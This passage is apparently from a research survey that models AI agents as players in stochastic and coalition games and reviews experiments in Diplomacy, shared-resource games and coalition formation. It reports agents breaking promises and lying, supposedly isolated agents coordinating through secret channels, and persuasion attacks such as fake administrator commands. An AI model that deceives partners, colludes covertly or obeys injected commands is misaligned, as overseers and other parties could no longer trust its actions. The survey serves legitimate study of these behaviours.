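Developers mostly train AI systems on material that doesn't respond to them, such as a fixed body of text, a frozen reward model or a fixed set of test questions. In June 2026, Trivedi and colleagues argued that this leaves out the most important feature of a system's use, that people, organisations and other programs observe the system and adapt to it. In the notation of the first section, the transition rule $P$ stays the same, but $P_\sigma$, which is what the system experiences, changes with the others' strategies.

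Let $J_{\text{train}}$ be the system's expected total payoff if the other agents go on behaving as they did in the training data, and $J_{\text{deploy}}$ its expected total once they have responded. Trivedi and colleagues call the difference the train-test-deploy gap. They call a system self-undermining if the change that most improves $J_{\text{train}}$ lowers $J_{\text{deploy}}$. They give four conditions for this:

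1. The other agents choose best responses to the system.
2. Their responses change smoothly as the system changes.
3. The change would still improve $J_{\text{deploy}}$ if the others' strategies stayed fixed.
4. The others' adaptation harms the system.

If $\theta$ measures how aggressively agent $i$ exploits past patterns, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dJ_{\text{deploy}}}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J_{\text{deploy}}}{\partial\theta}+\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\partial J_{\text{deploy}}}{\partial\sigma_j}\,\frac{d\sigma_j}{d\theta}.$$

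The first term is the direct gain, and the sum is the effect of the others' responses. If the responses do enough harm to outweigh the direct gain, the total is negative.

In the fish war, suppose agent 1 learns from records in which each agent takes 9.5 per cent of the stock, half of the joint catch. If it treats agent 2's share as fixed, training raises its own share to 17.2 per cent. Once agent 1 is deployed, agent 2 takes 19 per cent of whatever agent 1 leaves, which is its best response when $\alpha=\gamma=0.9$. This difference between training and deployment leaves agent 1 as badly off as if each catch were 32 per cent smaller than it expected.

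But agent 1 gains from its greed. In training, the larger share is worth as much to it as an 18 per cent larger catch in every period. In deployment, the gain rises to 24 per cent, because agent 2 takes less when agent 1 takes more. For agent 2, the effect is equivalent to losing 37 per cent of its catch.

The example also shows that the formula for the fourth condition is too weak. The formula, $\partial J_{\text{deploy}}/\partial\sigma_j<0$, requires only that agent 1 does worse if agent 2 fishes more, which is true here. The other three conditions also hold until agent 1's share reaches about 16 per cent. The result still fails because agent 2 responds by fishing less, which helps agent 1, and a stronger response would help it more. The proof works only if the responses move in a harmful direction, a requirement that appears in the condition's wording but not in its formula.

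One of Trivedi and colleagues' own examples has the same pattern. Pricing algorithms that adapt to each other can learn to keep prices above the competitive level, which benefits the sellers at their customers' expense.

In the three-agent example, by contrast, the argument holds. A holder that assumed its partner would stay would expect to earn 1 per period for ever after it stopped paying, a total of 10. But the partner would leave, so stopping would be worth at most 3.78, compared with 6.55 for continuing to pay. Whether exploitation harms the exploiter therefore depends on the game. In both examples, however, records of past behaviour can mislead an agent whose presence changes that behaviour.

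The argument goes further when it claims that systems trained alone won't cooperate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on AI agents, finds language models surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest but surprisingly poor at games that require coordination. Their cooperation in the first kind of game counts against a simple version of the argument. Their poor coordination fits the argument better, because Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones.

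An agent may also adapt without further training. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) treats a language model as a roughly Bayesian learner that forecasts an opponent's next move from the rules and history in its prompt. The evidence it cites comes from repeated, stationary environments, so it is weaker support for cases where opponents are adapting too.

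Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a capable enough agent could predict everyone's responses, because large-scale deployment creates unprecedented situations, people react to predictions about them, and there are too many possible joint behaviours to model. Equilibrium analysis addresses the second difficulty, since an equilibrium is a forecast that stays correct when everyone knows it. The other two are as much of a problem when writing down a stochastic game as when training an agent in isolation. Trivedi and colleagues add that open societies may reject a system that steers people without giving them a way to object, even if its predictions are correct.

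They also consider the objection that one well-aligned system would be easier to oversee than many interacting ones. They reply that even a single system has to deal with people, institutions and other programs once it is in use. This is a good reason to model these interactions, though it doesn't show that more agents would be safer.

### Hidden alliances and beliefs

In the basic model, every agent sees the whole state. AI agents with different owners usually can't see each other's reserves, private messages or agreements. A partially observable stochastic game drops this assumption. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define it by adding two things to the agents, states, actions and payoffs:

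- an initial distribution $b_0$, which gives the probability of each starting state;
- a set $O_i$ of signals that each agent $i$ may receive.

The transition rule becomes $P(s',o\mid s,a)$, the probability that joint action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and to the signals $o=(o_1,\dots,o_n)$. Each agent sees only its own signal and must infer the rest.

Suppose agent 1 controls the cluster, and agent 3 thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that agent 2 is secretly allied with agent 1. Each week agent 2 has an opportunity to attack agent 1 and holds back. If the probability of holding back is 90 per cent when the two are allied and 30 per cent when they aren't, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an alliance by 3 each week. The last column uses the probabilities from the first section, where agent 3 has a 10 per cent chance of seizing the cluster if agent 2 supports agent 1 and a 50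 per cent chance if it doesn't.

| Acts of restraint | Odds of an alliance | Probability of an alliance | Agent 3's chance of seizing the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 46% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% | 40% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% | 20% |

After three quiet weeks, agent 3's estimate of its own chances has fallen by more than half, although nothing it can see has changed. Agent 2 attacks 10 per cent of the time as an ally and 70 per cent of the time otherwise, so if it then attacked, the probability of an alliance would fall from 75 to 30 per cent.

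The multiplication is valid only if each act is separate evidence. If agent 2 held back for three weeks because of a single hardware fault, agent 3 should count the restraint only once.

Agent 3 needs a theory of how allies behave to find the factor of 3. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues derive one from the game itself in *Theory of Minds* (2019). They calculate what agents would do if they planned as a team to maximise their joint payoff, and what each would do if it planned for itself. They then assume that an agent chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q$ is the value of the action under the plan and $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. At $\beta=1$, the 90 and 30 per cent probabilities of restraint mean that its value is about 2.2 higher than that of attacking for an ally and about 0.85 lower for a non-ally. With the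 same values, the probabilities at $\beta=0.5$ are 75 and 40 per cent. Restraint is then weaker evidence, and three acts of restraint raise the probability of an alliance only to about 43 per cent.

Shum and colleagues tested the method on scenes with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare is worth 1 point to one hunter, while a stag is worth 20 but takes at least two hunters to catch. Thirty-seven people judged who was cooperating with whom from a few moves in each of nine scenes, and the method's inferences closely matched their judgments.

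If agents 1 and 2 are allies and expect agent 3 to treat restraint as a sign of an alliance, they can mislead it by staging a harmless attack. Their choice depends on what they think agent 3 believes, and agent 3 has to consider this before it takes the attack as evidence that they are not allied. *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls beliefs about others' beliefs first-order, beliefs about those second-order, and so on without end.

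*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) limits how many levels deep agents reason about each other's reasoning. At the lowest level, an agent uses a simple model of the others, such as one in which all their actions are equally likely. At each higher level, an agent assumes that the others reason one level less deeply than it does. An opponent that reasons one level further can exploit this limit, but without the limit, agents can only approximate their best plans.

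Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also show what an agent loses by treating another agent as noise. In their example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door has a payoff of 10, and opening the tiger's door has a payoff of -100. The agent can first listen for growls, which indicate the tiger's door correctly 85 per cent of the time. If the agent is alone, two growls from the left make it 97 per cent sure that the tiger is there. If there is a 20 per cent chance each turn that another agent opens a door and the tiger then moves at random, the same growls make it only 95 per cent sure, and the expected payoff from opening the right-hand door falls from 6.7 to 4.8. An agent that treats these interruptions as random can never learn when the other agent is likely to open a door.

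Bernstein and colleagues point out that agents with different signals have no shared belief that could serve as the state of an ordinary stochastic game. Each agent has to form beliefs about both the actual state and the others' plans. With two actions and two signals, each agent has 32,768 possible plans for four periods and over two billion for five.

*Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) recovers an ordinary game by using as its states the probabilities that follow from public information. This game has uncountably many states, since a probability can be any number between 0 and 1. The method also assumes that these probabilities don't depend on the agents' strategies. The alliance example violates this assumption, because how strongly restraint suggests an alliance depends on how often allies hold back, which is part of their strategy.

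Even an agent with accurate beliefs may not act on them. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared the beliefs about hidden states that open-weight language models reported with those decoded from their internal activity. The decoded beliefs were much more accurate than the reported ones, though brittle. In about 95 per cent of games, the models would have earned more by acting optimally on the decoded beliefs. A modeller who assumes that such agents act optimally on their beliefs may therefore predict better play than the agents show.

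### Agents that join, leave or are copied

Owners can start, stop and copy AI agents at any time, whereas the set of players $N$ in a stochastic game is fixed. The usual remedy is to include every agent that might ever take part and record in the state which of them are active. An inactive agent has one action, "do nothing", and receives nothing. The number of states grows quickly, since twenty possible agents can be active in about a million combinations. If there is no limit on the number of agents, the number of states is infinite and Fink's existence theorem no longer applies.

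A chance of leaving the game makes an agent less patient, just as a chance of the game ending would. If an agent has a weekly discount factor of 0.99, faces a 10 per cent chance of replacement each week, and cares nothing about its successor, it acts as if its discount factor were 0.891. Its allies should then expect it to be less patient than its payoffs alone suggest.

Copying is harder to model because the number of agents afterwards is unclear. If two copies run the same program on the same input without separate randomness, they always act alike, so the modeller can treat them as one agent. If they have the same payoffs but receive different information, they are a team. If their owners give them different tasks, they may become rivals.

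The rules also determine whether copying pays. Take the contest formula from the section on holdings, and suppose an agent with 6 units faces a rival with 3. It can fight as one agent or split into two copies with 3 units each:

| Exponent $m$ | Chance of winning as one agent | Chance that one of two copies wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 80% | 67% |

Splitting helps an agent only when $m$ is below 1, because each extra unit then adds less to its strength than the one before. Rules that count agents instead of resources reward copying more directly. In Kalandrakis's three-member legislature, a member that could add a copy of itself would raise the chance that it or its copy makes the next proposal from 1/3 to 1/2.

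*An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a more limited form of openness. Each run starts with a team drawn at random from two pools of agents, one that the developer controls and one that it does not. The developer trains its own agents to maximize the expected team payoff over all possible draws. On modified versions of two standard benchmarks, the paper's methods made learning more efficient and improved play with unfamiliar teammates.

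The framework assumes that the team stays the same during a run and that everyone shares one payoff. It therefore helps with unfamiliar partners, but not with an agent that copies itself halfway through a dispute or one that joins to take resources from the others.

### Payoffs that change or are unknown

In a stochastic game, the payoff functions $r_i$ are fixed and every agent knows them. But developers can retrain an AI agent to pursue something else, and even they may be unsure of its current goals. The modeller can treat retraining as a change of state if the state records which version of the agent is running. A developer who decides when to retrain in response to events in the game becomes another agent.

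An alliance can survive a fairly high risk of retraining. In the server example from the section on alliances, two agents share until one fails to, with $\gamma=0.9$. Suppose that each week agent 2 has a probability $\rho$ of being retrained into a version that never shares. If agent 1 learns of this at once, it has reason to keep sharing as long as $\rho$ is at most 0.63. If it finds out only when agent 2 fails to share, the limit falls to about 0.39. Announcing changes to a model would therefore help its allies keep trusting it.

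The calculation requires agent 1 to know the risk and what the new version would do. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi handle unclear goals by including them in what they call an agent's type, along with its beliefs and abilities. Other agents start with a probability for each type and update it from the agent's behaviour, as agent 3 did for the alliance. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) also builds a stochastic game in which others generally can't observe an agent's internal state. Hidden payoffs are then part of a partially observable state.

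Observing a partner may still not reveal its type. A partner that values the holder's success and one that only wants the holder's payments will behave identically until the payments stop. To tell them apart, the holder may have to stop the payments and risk the alliance.

The same language model can rank outcomes differently under different prompts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) represents this with a function that maps each prompt to a probability distribution over payoff functions. If the prompt is fixed, the modeller can treat the language model and its prompt as one agent. But messages from other agents often become part of the prompt, so a rival might change an agent's preferences as well as its information. The state therefore has to include the current prompt.

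People's payoffs can depend on the past too. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, model AI agents as maximising expected payoff and people as judging outcomes against a reference point $r$. With typical parameter values, a person values outcome $o$ at

$$(o-r)^{0.88}\ \text{ if } o\ge r,\qquad -2.25\,(r-o)^{0.88}\ \text{ if } o<r.$$

Someone used to 2 hours of computing time values an allocation of 4 hours at about 1.8, while someone used to 6 hours values it at about −4.1. If the state records only the current allocation, it is the same in both cases. The modeller can distinguish them by adding the reference point, the amount each person is used to, to the state.

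This solves only part of the problem, because people in the model also give too much weight to small probabilities. Someone who is indifferent between two actions may therefore not be indifferent between either action and a random mix of them. Standard existence proofs rely on that indifference. Waldner and colleagues explain that without it a game may have no Nash equilibrium, so they use a weaker equilibrium concept based on the agents' beliefs.

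### Actions that nobody listed

A stochastic game needs a list of actions for each agent, but an agent that writes in ordinary language can say almost anything. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, it can write $10^{100}$ different messages of 20 pieces. *MINDGAMES* treats every possible text as an action, then marks out the smaller set that the game software can interpret. In *Strat-Reasoner*, the state is the dialogue so far, so no state recurs within a conversation.

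A modeller can often group messages by their effects, treating a thousand ways of offering an alliance as one action, "offer an alliance to agent 2", and ignoring small talk. This works well if the rules define what an offer does, but badly if the wording affects whether agents accept, because messages in the same group may then have different chances of acceptance. The modeller can use an average chance, but it will be wrong once agents learn which wording works.

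Actions that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages and acted together. A model of isolated agents would have no action for sending such a message, and would treat the agents' choices as independent.

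Suppose two agents each attack in 10 per cent of weeks. If they choose independently, they attack together in 1 per cent of weeks, or about once in two years. If they coordinate through a secret channel, they could attack together about once every ten weeks. Each agent's record would look the same in both cases, so a defender has to check how often the attacks coincide.

The defender also has to give a secret channel some probability at the start, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents* formally requires its learners not to rule out anything that can actually happen. Adding a general possibility such as "these agents are coordinating somehow" helps a modeller detect coordination, but the modeller can't work out the best response without knowing what the channel allows.

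An agent may be unable to choose among even a few actions with the intended probabilities. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models fail when asked to sample from relatively simple distributions. If an agent intends to guard each of two entrances half the time but guards one 70 per cent of the time, an attacker who notices can target the other, which is unguarded 70 per cent of the time. An external random number generator would help, although the paper notes that such generators keep an internal state, while developers typically run language models as separate calls with no memory between them.

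### Two rival frames

A characteristic-function game describes alliances much more briefly than a stochastic game does. It consists of a set of agents and a function $v$ that gives the total payoff each coalition can achieve, with no states, dates or individual actions. It is useful for deciding how allies should divide what they earn, whereas in a stochastic game the answer depends on the bargaining rules.

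The Shapley value is a standard answer. Suppose agent 1 can earn 2 alone, agent 2 can earn 3 alone, and together they can earn 9. Cooperation adds 4, which they split equally, so agent 1 receives 4 and agent 2 receives 5. As Wang and colleagues explain, this is the only rule that satisfies three axioms, in a setting where an agent that contributes nothing receives nothing:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
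- Symmetry: interchangeable agents receive equal shares.
- Additivity: if two games are combined, each agent receives the sum of its shares in them.

The function $v$ gives each coalition a single number, which leaves out much of what matters when resources change hands. In the three-agent example, the agents are interchangeable and the total is 10, so each has a Shapley value of 3.33. In the stochastic game, the holder has 6.55, its partner 3.45 and the outsider nothing. The Shapley value matches an agent's expected payoff before it knows its role, but it doesn't explain why the holder pays its partner 0.345 per period. A single number per coalition also fails in the fish war, where a coalition's catch depends on whether the outsiders are allied.

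Wang and colleagues combine the two frames by attaching a separate characteristic-function game to each state and linking the states through their dynamics. This lets them separate what the developer's own agents contribute from what depends on outsiders. If the developer controls only agent 1 in the example above, its own agent contributes 2 of the total of 9, and the other 7 depends on agent 2.

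In an agent-based simulation, researchers program each agent with rules of behaviour, run the system many times and observe what happens. Because the rules need not be best responses, simulation is better suited to mixed populations of people, simple programs and learning agents, and to the period before behaviour settles. It can also show which of several equilibria a population tends to reach, as the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues did for cooperation.

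A simulation alone doesn't show whether an agent could do better by acting differently. Researchers who simulate the wasteful equilibrium of the unowned cluster will see constant disputes. They have to compare alternative strategies to learn that this behavior is an equilibrium and that a coin toss would leave both agents better off.

Trivedi and colleagues want tests of AI systems to be more like this kind of simulation. In the dynamic tests they propose, the other participants adapt to the system, so its score depends on their responses. The designer has to decide how those participants learn, how deeply they reason about the system and which kind of equilibrium the score should measure. Trivedi and colleagues say existing multi-agent testbeds are a step forward but don't yet meet all their requirements.

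| Frame | What the researcher specifies | What it explains best | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic game | States, actions, payoffs, transition rule | Whether an agent gains by changing its strategy, and how today's choices affect later ones | Actions and agents missing from the model, and often which equilibrium will occur |
| Characteristic-function game | The total each coalition can achieve | How allies might divide their gains | Timing, chance, and effects between coalitions |
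| Agent-based simulation | Rules of behaviour and of the environment | How a varied population changes over time | Whether better strategies exist, unless researchers test them |

If a simulation's next state depends only on its current state and the agents' actions, and each agent has a payoff, the simulation is a run of a stochastic game in which the agents follow particular strategies. Researchers can therefore use the same environment to observe how AI agents behave and to check whether any of them would gain by behaving differently.

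## What AI agents have done in games of resources and alliances

### Diplomacy without messages

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 cities called supply centres. A player with more centres can build more units, and a player who captures 18 centres wins, as *Should I Trust You?* (2025) explains. The state includes the position of every unit and the owner of every centre, but not the alliances. Two players are allies only in that their units help each other, and either player can stop helping at any time.

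The game's players all write down their orders at the same time, and the orders fully determine the next position. Since all units are equally strong, one unit can't drive out another without the support of a third. The third unit can belong to a different player, so players have reason to cooperate even though only one of them can win.

Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, trained agents by reinforcement learning for a version without messages. A turn can have $10^{21}$ or more legal joint actions, far too many for an exact best response. To choose one player's orders, their method takes three steps:

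1. A neural network suggests a small set of possible orders.
2. The program samples orders for the other six players from the current strategy or earlier ones.
3. It estimates the value of each resulting position and picks the orders with the best average.

The network, which starts by imitating human players, then learns to imitate these choices, and the cycle repeats.

Anthony and colleagues tested three variants, with five training runs each. A single agent from the most successful variant scored 20.4 per cent against six copies of DipNet, an earlier program that imitated people; seven equal players would score 14.3 per cent each. A single DipNet scored 1.4 per cent against six copies of the new agent. The new strategies were still far from an equilibrium, because an opponent that searched for replies to them could win up to 48 per cent of its games against six copies of the agent it was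 targeting.

DipNet's input included what its designers called "alliance features". Anthony and colleagues replaced these with the previous position and the orders given since. Their agents could therefore respond to who had just helped whom, but alliances appeared in the input only as patterns in the moves.

In 2022 Meta AI introduced Diplodocus, which also played without messages. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a professional player named Zijlstra recalls that Diplodocus opened as a naval power when it played Germany, traditionally a land power. Zijlstra still avoids the full opening because it makes Germany depend entirely on one alliance.

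### Negotiation and broken promises

Meta AI's Cicero (2022) played the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. It combined a 2.7-billion-parameter language model with a separate planning method and reached human-level play after training on human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that attributes Cicero's success mainly to better strategy rather than better communication.

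Duffy and colleagues built software that lets general-purpose language models play without special training. Each agent receives a description of the board, its private diary and its ratings of the other players, from −2 for an enemy to 2 for an ally. The agents update these ratings after each round of negotiation. The ratings are part of each agent's memory, not the game's rules, so two players can rate their relationship differently, and a player rated as an ally can still attack.

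In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. The ratings usually fell steeply as a model gained supply centres, but Claude Opus 4 was the exception. The supply centres a model held therefore affected its alliances, although no rule connected the two.

Friendly relations may also have hurt the performance of OpenAI's o3. It outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without messages but by only 0.65 with them, a lead that could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 became reluctant to take territory from its friends. This explanation fits o3's unusually good ratings, but the evidence comes from one pair of models.

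Broken promises were measured in eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises, and a second checked them against the next set of orders. The table gives the percentage of each kind of promise that the models broke.

| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
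| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51 per cent. Kimi-K2's more frequent promises of joint attacks explain little of the difference. If Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, but broken each kind at the rate it actually did, it would still have broken about 48 per cent.

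Duffy and colleagues conclude that models break the promises that would limit them most, but incompetence could produce much the same results. An agent can keep a promise to stay neutral by doing nothing, whereas keeping a promise to support an ally requires a valid order that matches the ally's move. The models often got support orders wrong, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The judging was also uncertain, as the judges agreed 84 per cent of the time in a check on 50 messages.

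*When Agents Lie* (2026) can separate some of these cases because each agent forms a private plan, makes a public announcement and then acts. An agent meant to deceive if its announcement differs from its plan, but may have changed its mind if only its action differs. The experiment has 126 conditions, each with 20 trials of a ten-round game among five agents. The agents use GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

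Models also break promises in simpler group games. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), their actions differed from their public promises 56.6 per cent of the time, and the rate was almost the same in groups of three and groups of five. The paper warns against treating this rate as a measure of honesty, because some games offer many more chances to gain from a lie than others.

Messages can also change an alliance when nothing on the board has changed. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other power rated Turkey as an enemy, and gave Turkey a single phase to win them over. They tested six methods of persuasion 20 times each. Lies succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and commands from a fake administrator 31 per cent. All the targets ran on Mistral-Small, so other models may be harder to fool. A modeller who wants to predict the next orders in such a game needs the agents'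 private ratings as well as the official state.

### Shared stocks

Other experiments leave out conquest and test whether agents can preserve a common resource. In 2017 Leibo and colleagues introduced sequential social dilemmas, in which cooperation takes a series of actions instead of a single choice. The same year, Pérolat and colleagues had agents harvest a resource that regrows from what is left. In both studies the agents were small neural networks, and the states recorded positions and resources but no alliances. Anthony and colleagues cite such research as evidence that agents trained independently can end up uncooperative.

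GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, put language models in a similar position. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes how its resource pool works. The pool holds up to 100 units, and the game lasts at most 12 rounds. In each round, every agent decides how much to take, and whatever remains doubles, up to 100 units. The pool collapses if it falls below 5 units. In the original game, the agents also talk between harvests.

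Five agents can each take 10 units a round indefinitely, because the remaining 50 units grow back to 100. If each takes 11, the pool starts the second round at 90 units, the third at 70 and the fourth at 30, and it collapses during the fourth. Even a small excess exhausts the pool unless the agents notice the decline and cut back.

According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small share of models sustained the resource in GovSim, and most failures occurred because the agents could not reason about the long-term effects of extraction. In the fish war, by contrast, agents overuse the stock even though they foresee the result. A collapse in GovSim is therefore weak evidence that the agents had reached a bad equilibrium, since many of them seem not to have understood the game.

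Later versions change who has power over the stock. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives one agent the right to take everything that is left. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five agents write and vote on rules for their fishery, which the software then enforces. A rule in force belongs in the state, like the binding agreements in the section on alliances. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the rate at which the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the harvest couldn't support all five agents, because no sharing rule could then keep them all alive on fish alone.

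In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found that language models tended to cooperate when given the opportunity, both in sharing network capacity and in competing as producers in a market. Cooperation between producers can hurt buyers.

Using more capable AI agents doesn't reliably improve collective outcomes. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not produce cooperation, and *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that stronger models can make the collective outcome worse when resources are scarce. *Draining the Energy Commons* therefore recommends specifying the environment in which agents cooperated instead of calling a model cooperative.

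### Holdings that agents can seize

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) combined a shared stock with private holdings that agents can take from each other. Twenty agents, all running on GPT-5 mini, each hold industrial, green and military blocks. They depend on a common biosphere, and if it runs out, everyone loses. Each agent can attack its neighbours in a network. The state records the agents' blocks and the level of the biosphere, but no alliances.

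An attacker wins if it has more military blocks than its target. For example, if the attacker has 8 and the target has 5, each loses 5, and the attacker uses its remaining 3 to take up to 3 blocks of the target's industry. Unlike the contest formula in the section on holdings, this rule lets the two sides' holdings fully determine the outcome of a fight, but the order of the attacks is random.

Bhandary and colleagues also misled the agents by telling them in the prompt that green industry could restore the biosphere, when in the program it could only slow the damage.

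The first 96 runs covered each combination of settings once. When agents could see their neighbours' holdings, they attacked almost three times as often, yet 22.6 per cent of the biosphere remained at the end. When they could not, only 3.5 per cent remained, and 39 of 48 runs ended with the biosphere exhausted.

In the next set of runs, all agents could see their neighbours, and in most settings they could also announce whom they would attack next.

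| | Without announcements | With announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the biosphere ran out | 40% | 7% |
| Runs in which several agents lasted to the end | 60% | 88% |
| Biosphere left | 26% | 42% |
| Agents left | 65% | 35% |
| Attacks per run | 303 | 334 |

With announcements, more agents fell to attacks, and the survivors, now fewer, kept more of the biosphere. If each industrial block uses one unit of biosphere per step, the 20 agents' starting holdings use 100 units per step, or 4,000 over a full run of 40 steps. These runs began with at least 6,000 units, so the agents exhausted the biosphere only by expanding.

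Some agents announced one thing and did another even when the prompt didn't mention lying. Explicit permission to lie mainly increased bluffs and diversions, not direct betrayals. When agents could also see how truthful their neighbours had been, the share of runs in which the biosphere ran out fell from 13 per cent to zero. This record of truthfulness works like the entry for broken promises in the first section. All these results come from a single model with a false belief about its environment, and the first 96 runs had no repetitions.

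### Training language models to reciprocate

The language models in these experiments were not trained further on their payoffs. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of such training in three two-player games: a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game of dividing items with publicly known values, and a new game called Trust-and-Split. Agents start each round with new items to divide, so their holdings from one round don't affect later ones. They see what happened in earlier rounds and may cooperate, but the rules don't include alliances.

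In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. One values each coin at 10 and the other at 1, but neither initially knows which role it has. They exchange messages and then each claims a number of coins. If both claim all ten, each gets five, and their payoffs are 50 and 5, for an average of 27.5. If they give every coin to the player who values coins more, the average is 50. Over many rounds both players do better this way, provided each gives up the coins when it values them less.

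Piche and colleagues first used ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent maximises its own payoff. Models from several families became greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their roles but then claimed all the coins.

The alternative, Advantage Alignment, changes what the agent learns from. An action's advantage is its value minus the average value of the agent's strategy in that state, $A=Q-V$. Ordinary training makes agent 1's action more likely if its own advantage $A^1_t$ is positive. Advantage Alignment instead uses

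$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k,$$

where $A^2_t$ is the advantage of the current joint action for agent 2, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the added term. The sum measures how well agent 1 has recently done. If it has done well, training favours actions that help agent 2. If it has done badly, training favours actions that hurt agent 2.

Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, $\beta=1$ and agent 1's advantage in the previous round was −2, because agent 2 took too much. Punishing agent 2 in the current round has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and −3 for agent 2. The formula gives $-1+0.9\times(-3)\times0.9\times(-2)=3.86$, so training makes the punishment more likely even though its advantage for agent 1 is negative.

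Piche and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-7B eight times in each game and ran 256 games with each trained agent. The table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split. The cooperative agents had learned to maximise the sum of both payoffs.

| Agents | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two cooperative agents | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
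| Two agents trained with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The reciprocating agents gained most of the benefit of cooperation and lost little to greedy opponents, but they took some advantage of unconditional cooperators.

Piche and colleagues then trained new opponents against fixed agents, much as Littman did in his soccer experiment. An opponent learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, which would have given the opponent the high-value role. New opponents trained against the reciprocating agents learned to cooperate instead.

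The training was less dependable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to train another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down. The method also needs the other agent's payoffs during training, which a competitor may not share. The games had only two players, so they can't show whether reciprocity would help an agent keep one ally against a third player.

### Alliances by consent

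*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes et al., 2020) studies games in which several agents can gain by joining forces against the rest, but each may also gain by letting its partners down. Agents that learned separately failed to form alliances, but a mechanism for signing contracts with each other helped them do so.

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) made the coalition structure the entire state. Six agents form groups to answer a question, with 203 possible coalition structures. Two agents run on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B. In each round, one agent can join another group or leave to work alone. An episode ends when no agent would choose to move or after 30 rounds. The agents hold no resources, and each question starts a new episode.

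Guo and colleagues call a grouping Nash-stable if no agent says it would rather be in another group or alone. They ran 2,400 episodes, 400 under each of six conditions. A fixed rule chose the groups in two conditions, and the models chose them in the other 1,600 episodes.

| How the groups formed | Stable episodes |
|---|---|
| At random | 28.3% |
| Each agent joined the group with the highest immediate value per member | 52.1% |
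| The models stated a preference directly | 41.8% |
| They reasoned step by step first | 58.4% |
| They did so several times and took the majority answer | 62.7% |
| They followed a set of questions about skills, value and coordination costs | 73.2% |

The last method also raised the accuracy of the answers, from 72 per cent with direct questions to 81 per cent. However, stability here doesn't mean that staying in the group pays. Guo and colleagues assign each group $S$ a value of

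$$v(S)=\text{coverage}-0.15\,|S|^{1.3},$$

where coverage is the average, over three skills, of the highest score in the group. Members share the value equally. With the scores in the paper, each agent gets between 0.51 and 0.57 by working alone, while no group of two or more gives its members more than about 0.19 each. By this formula, every agent should work alone. Yet in the paper's example of a stable episode, an agent stops working alone to join two others.

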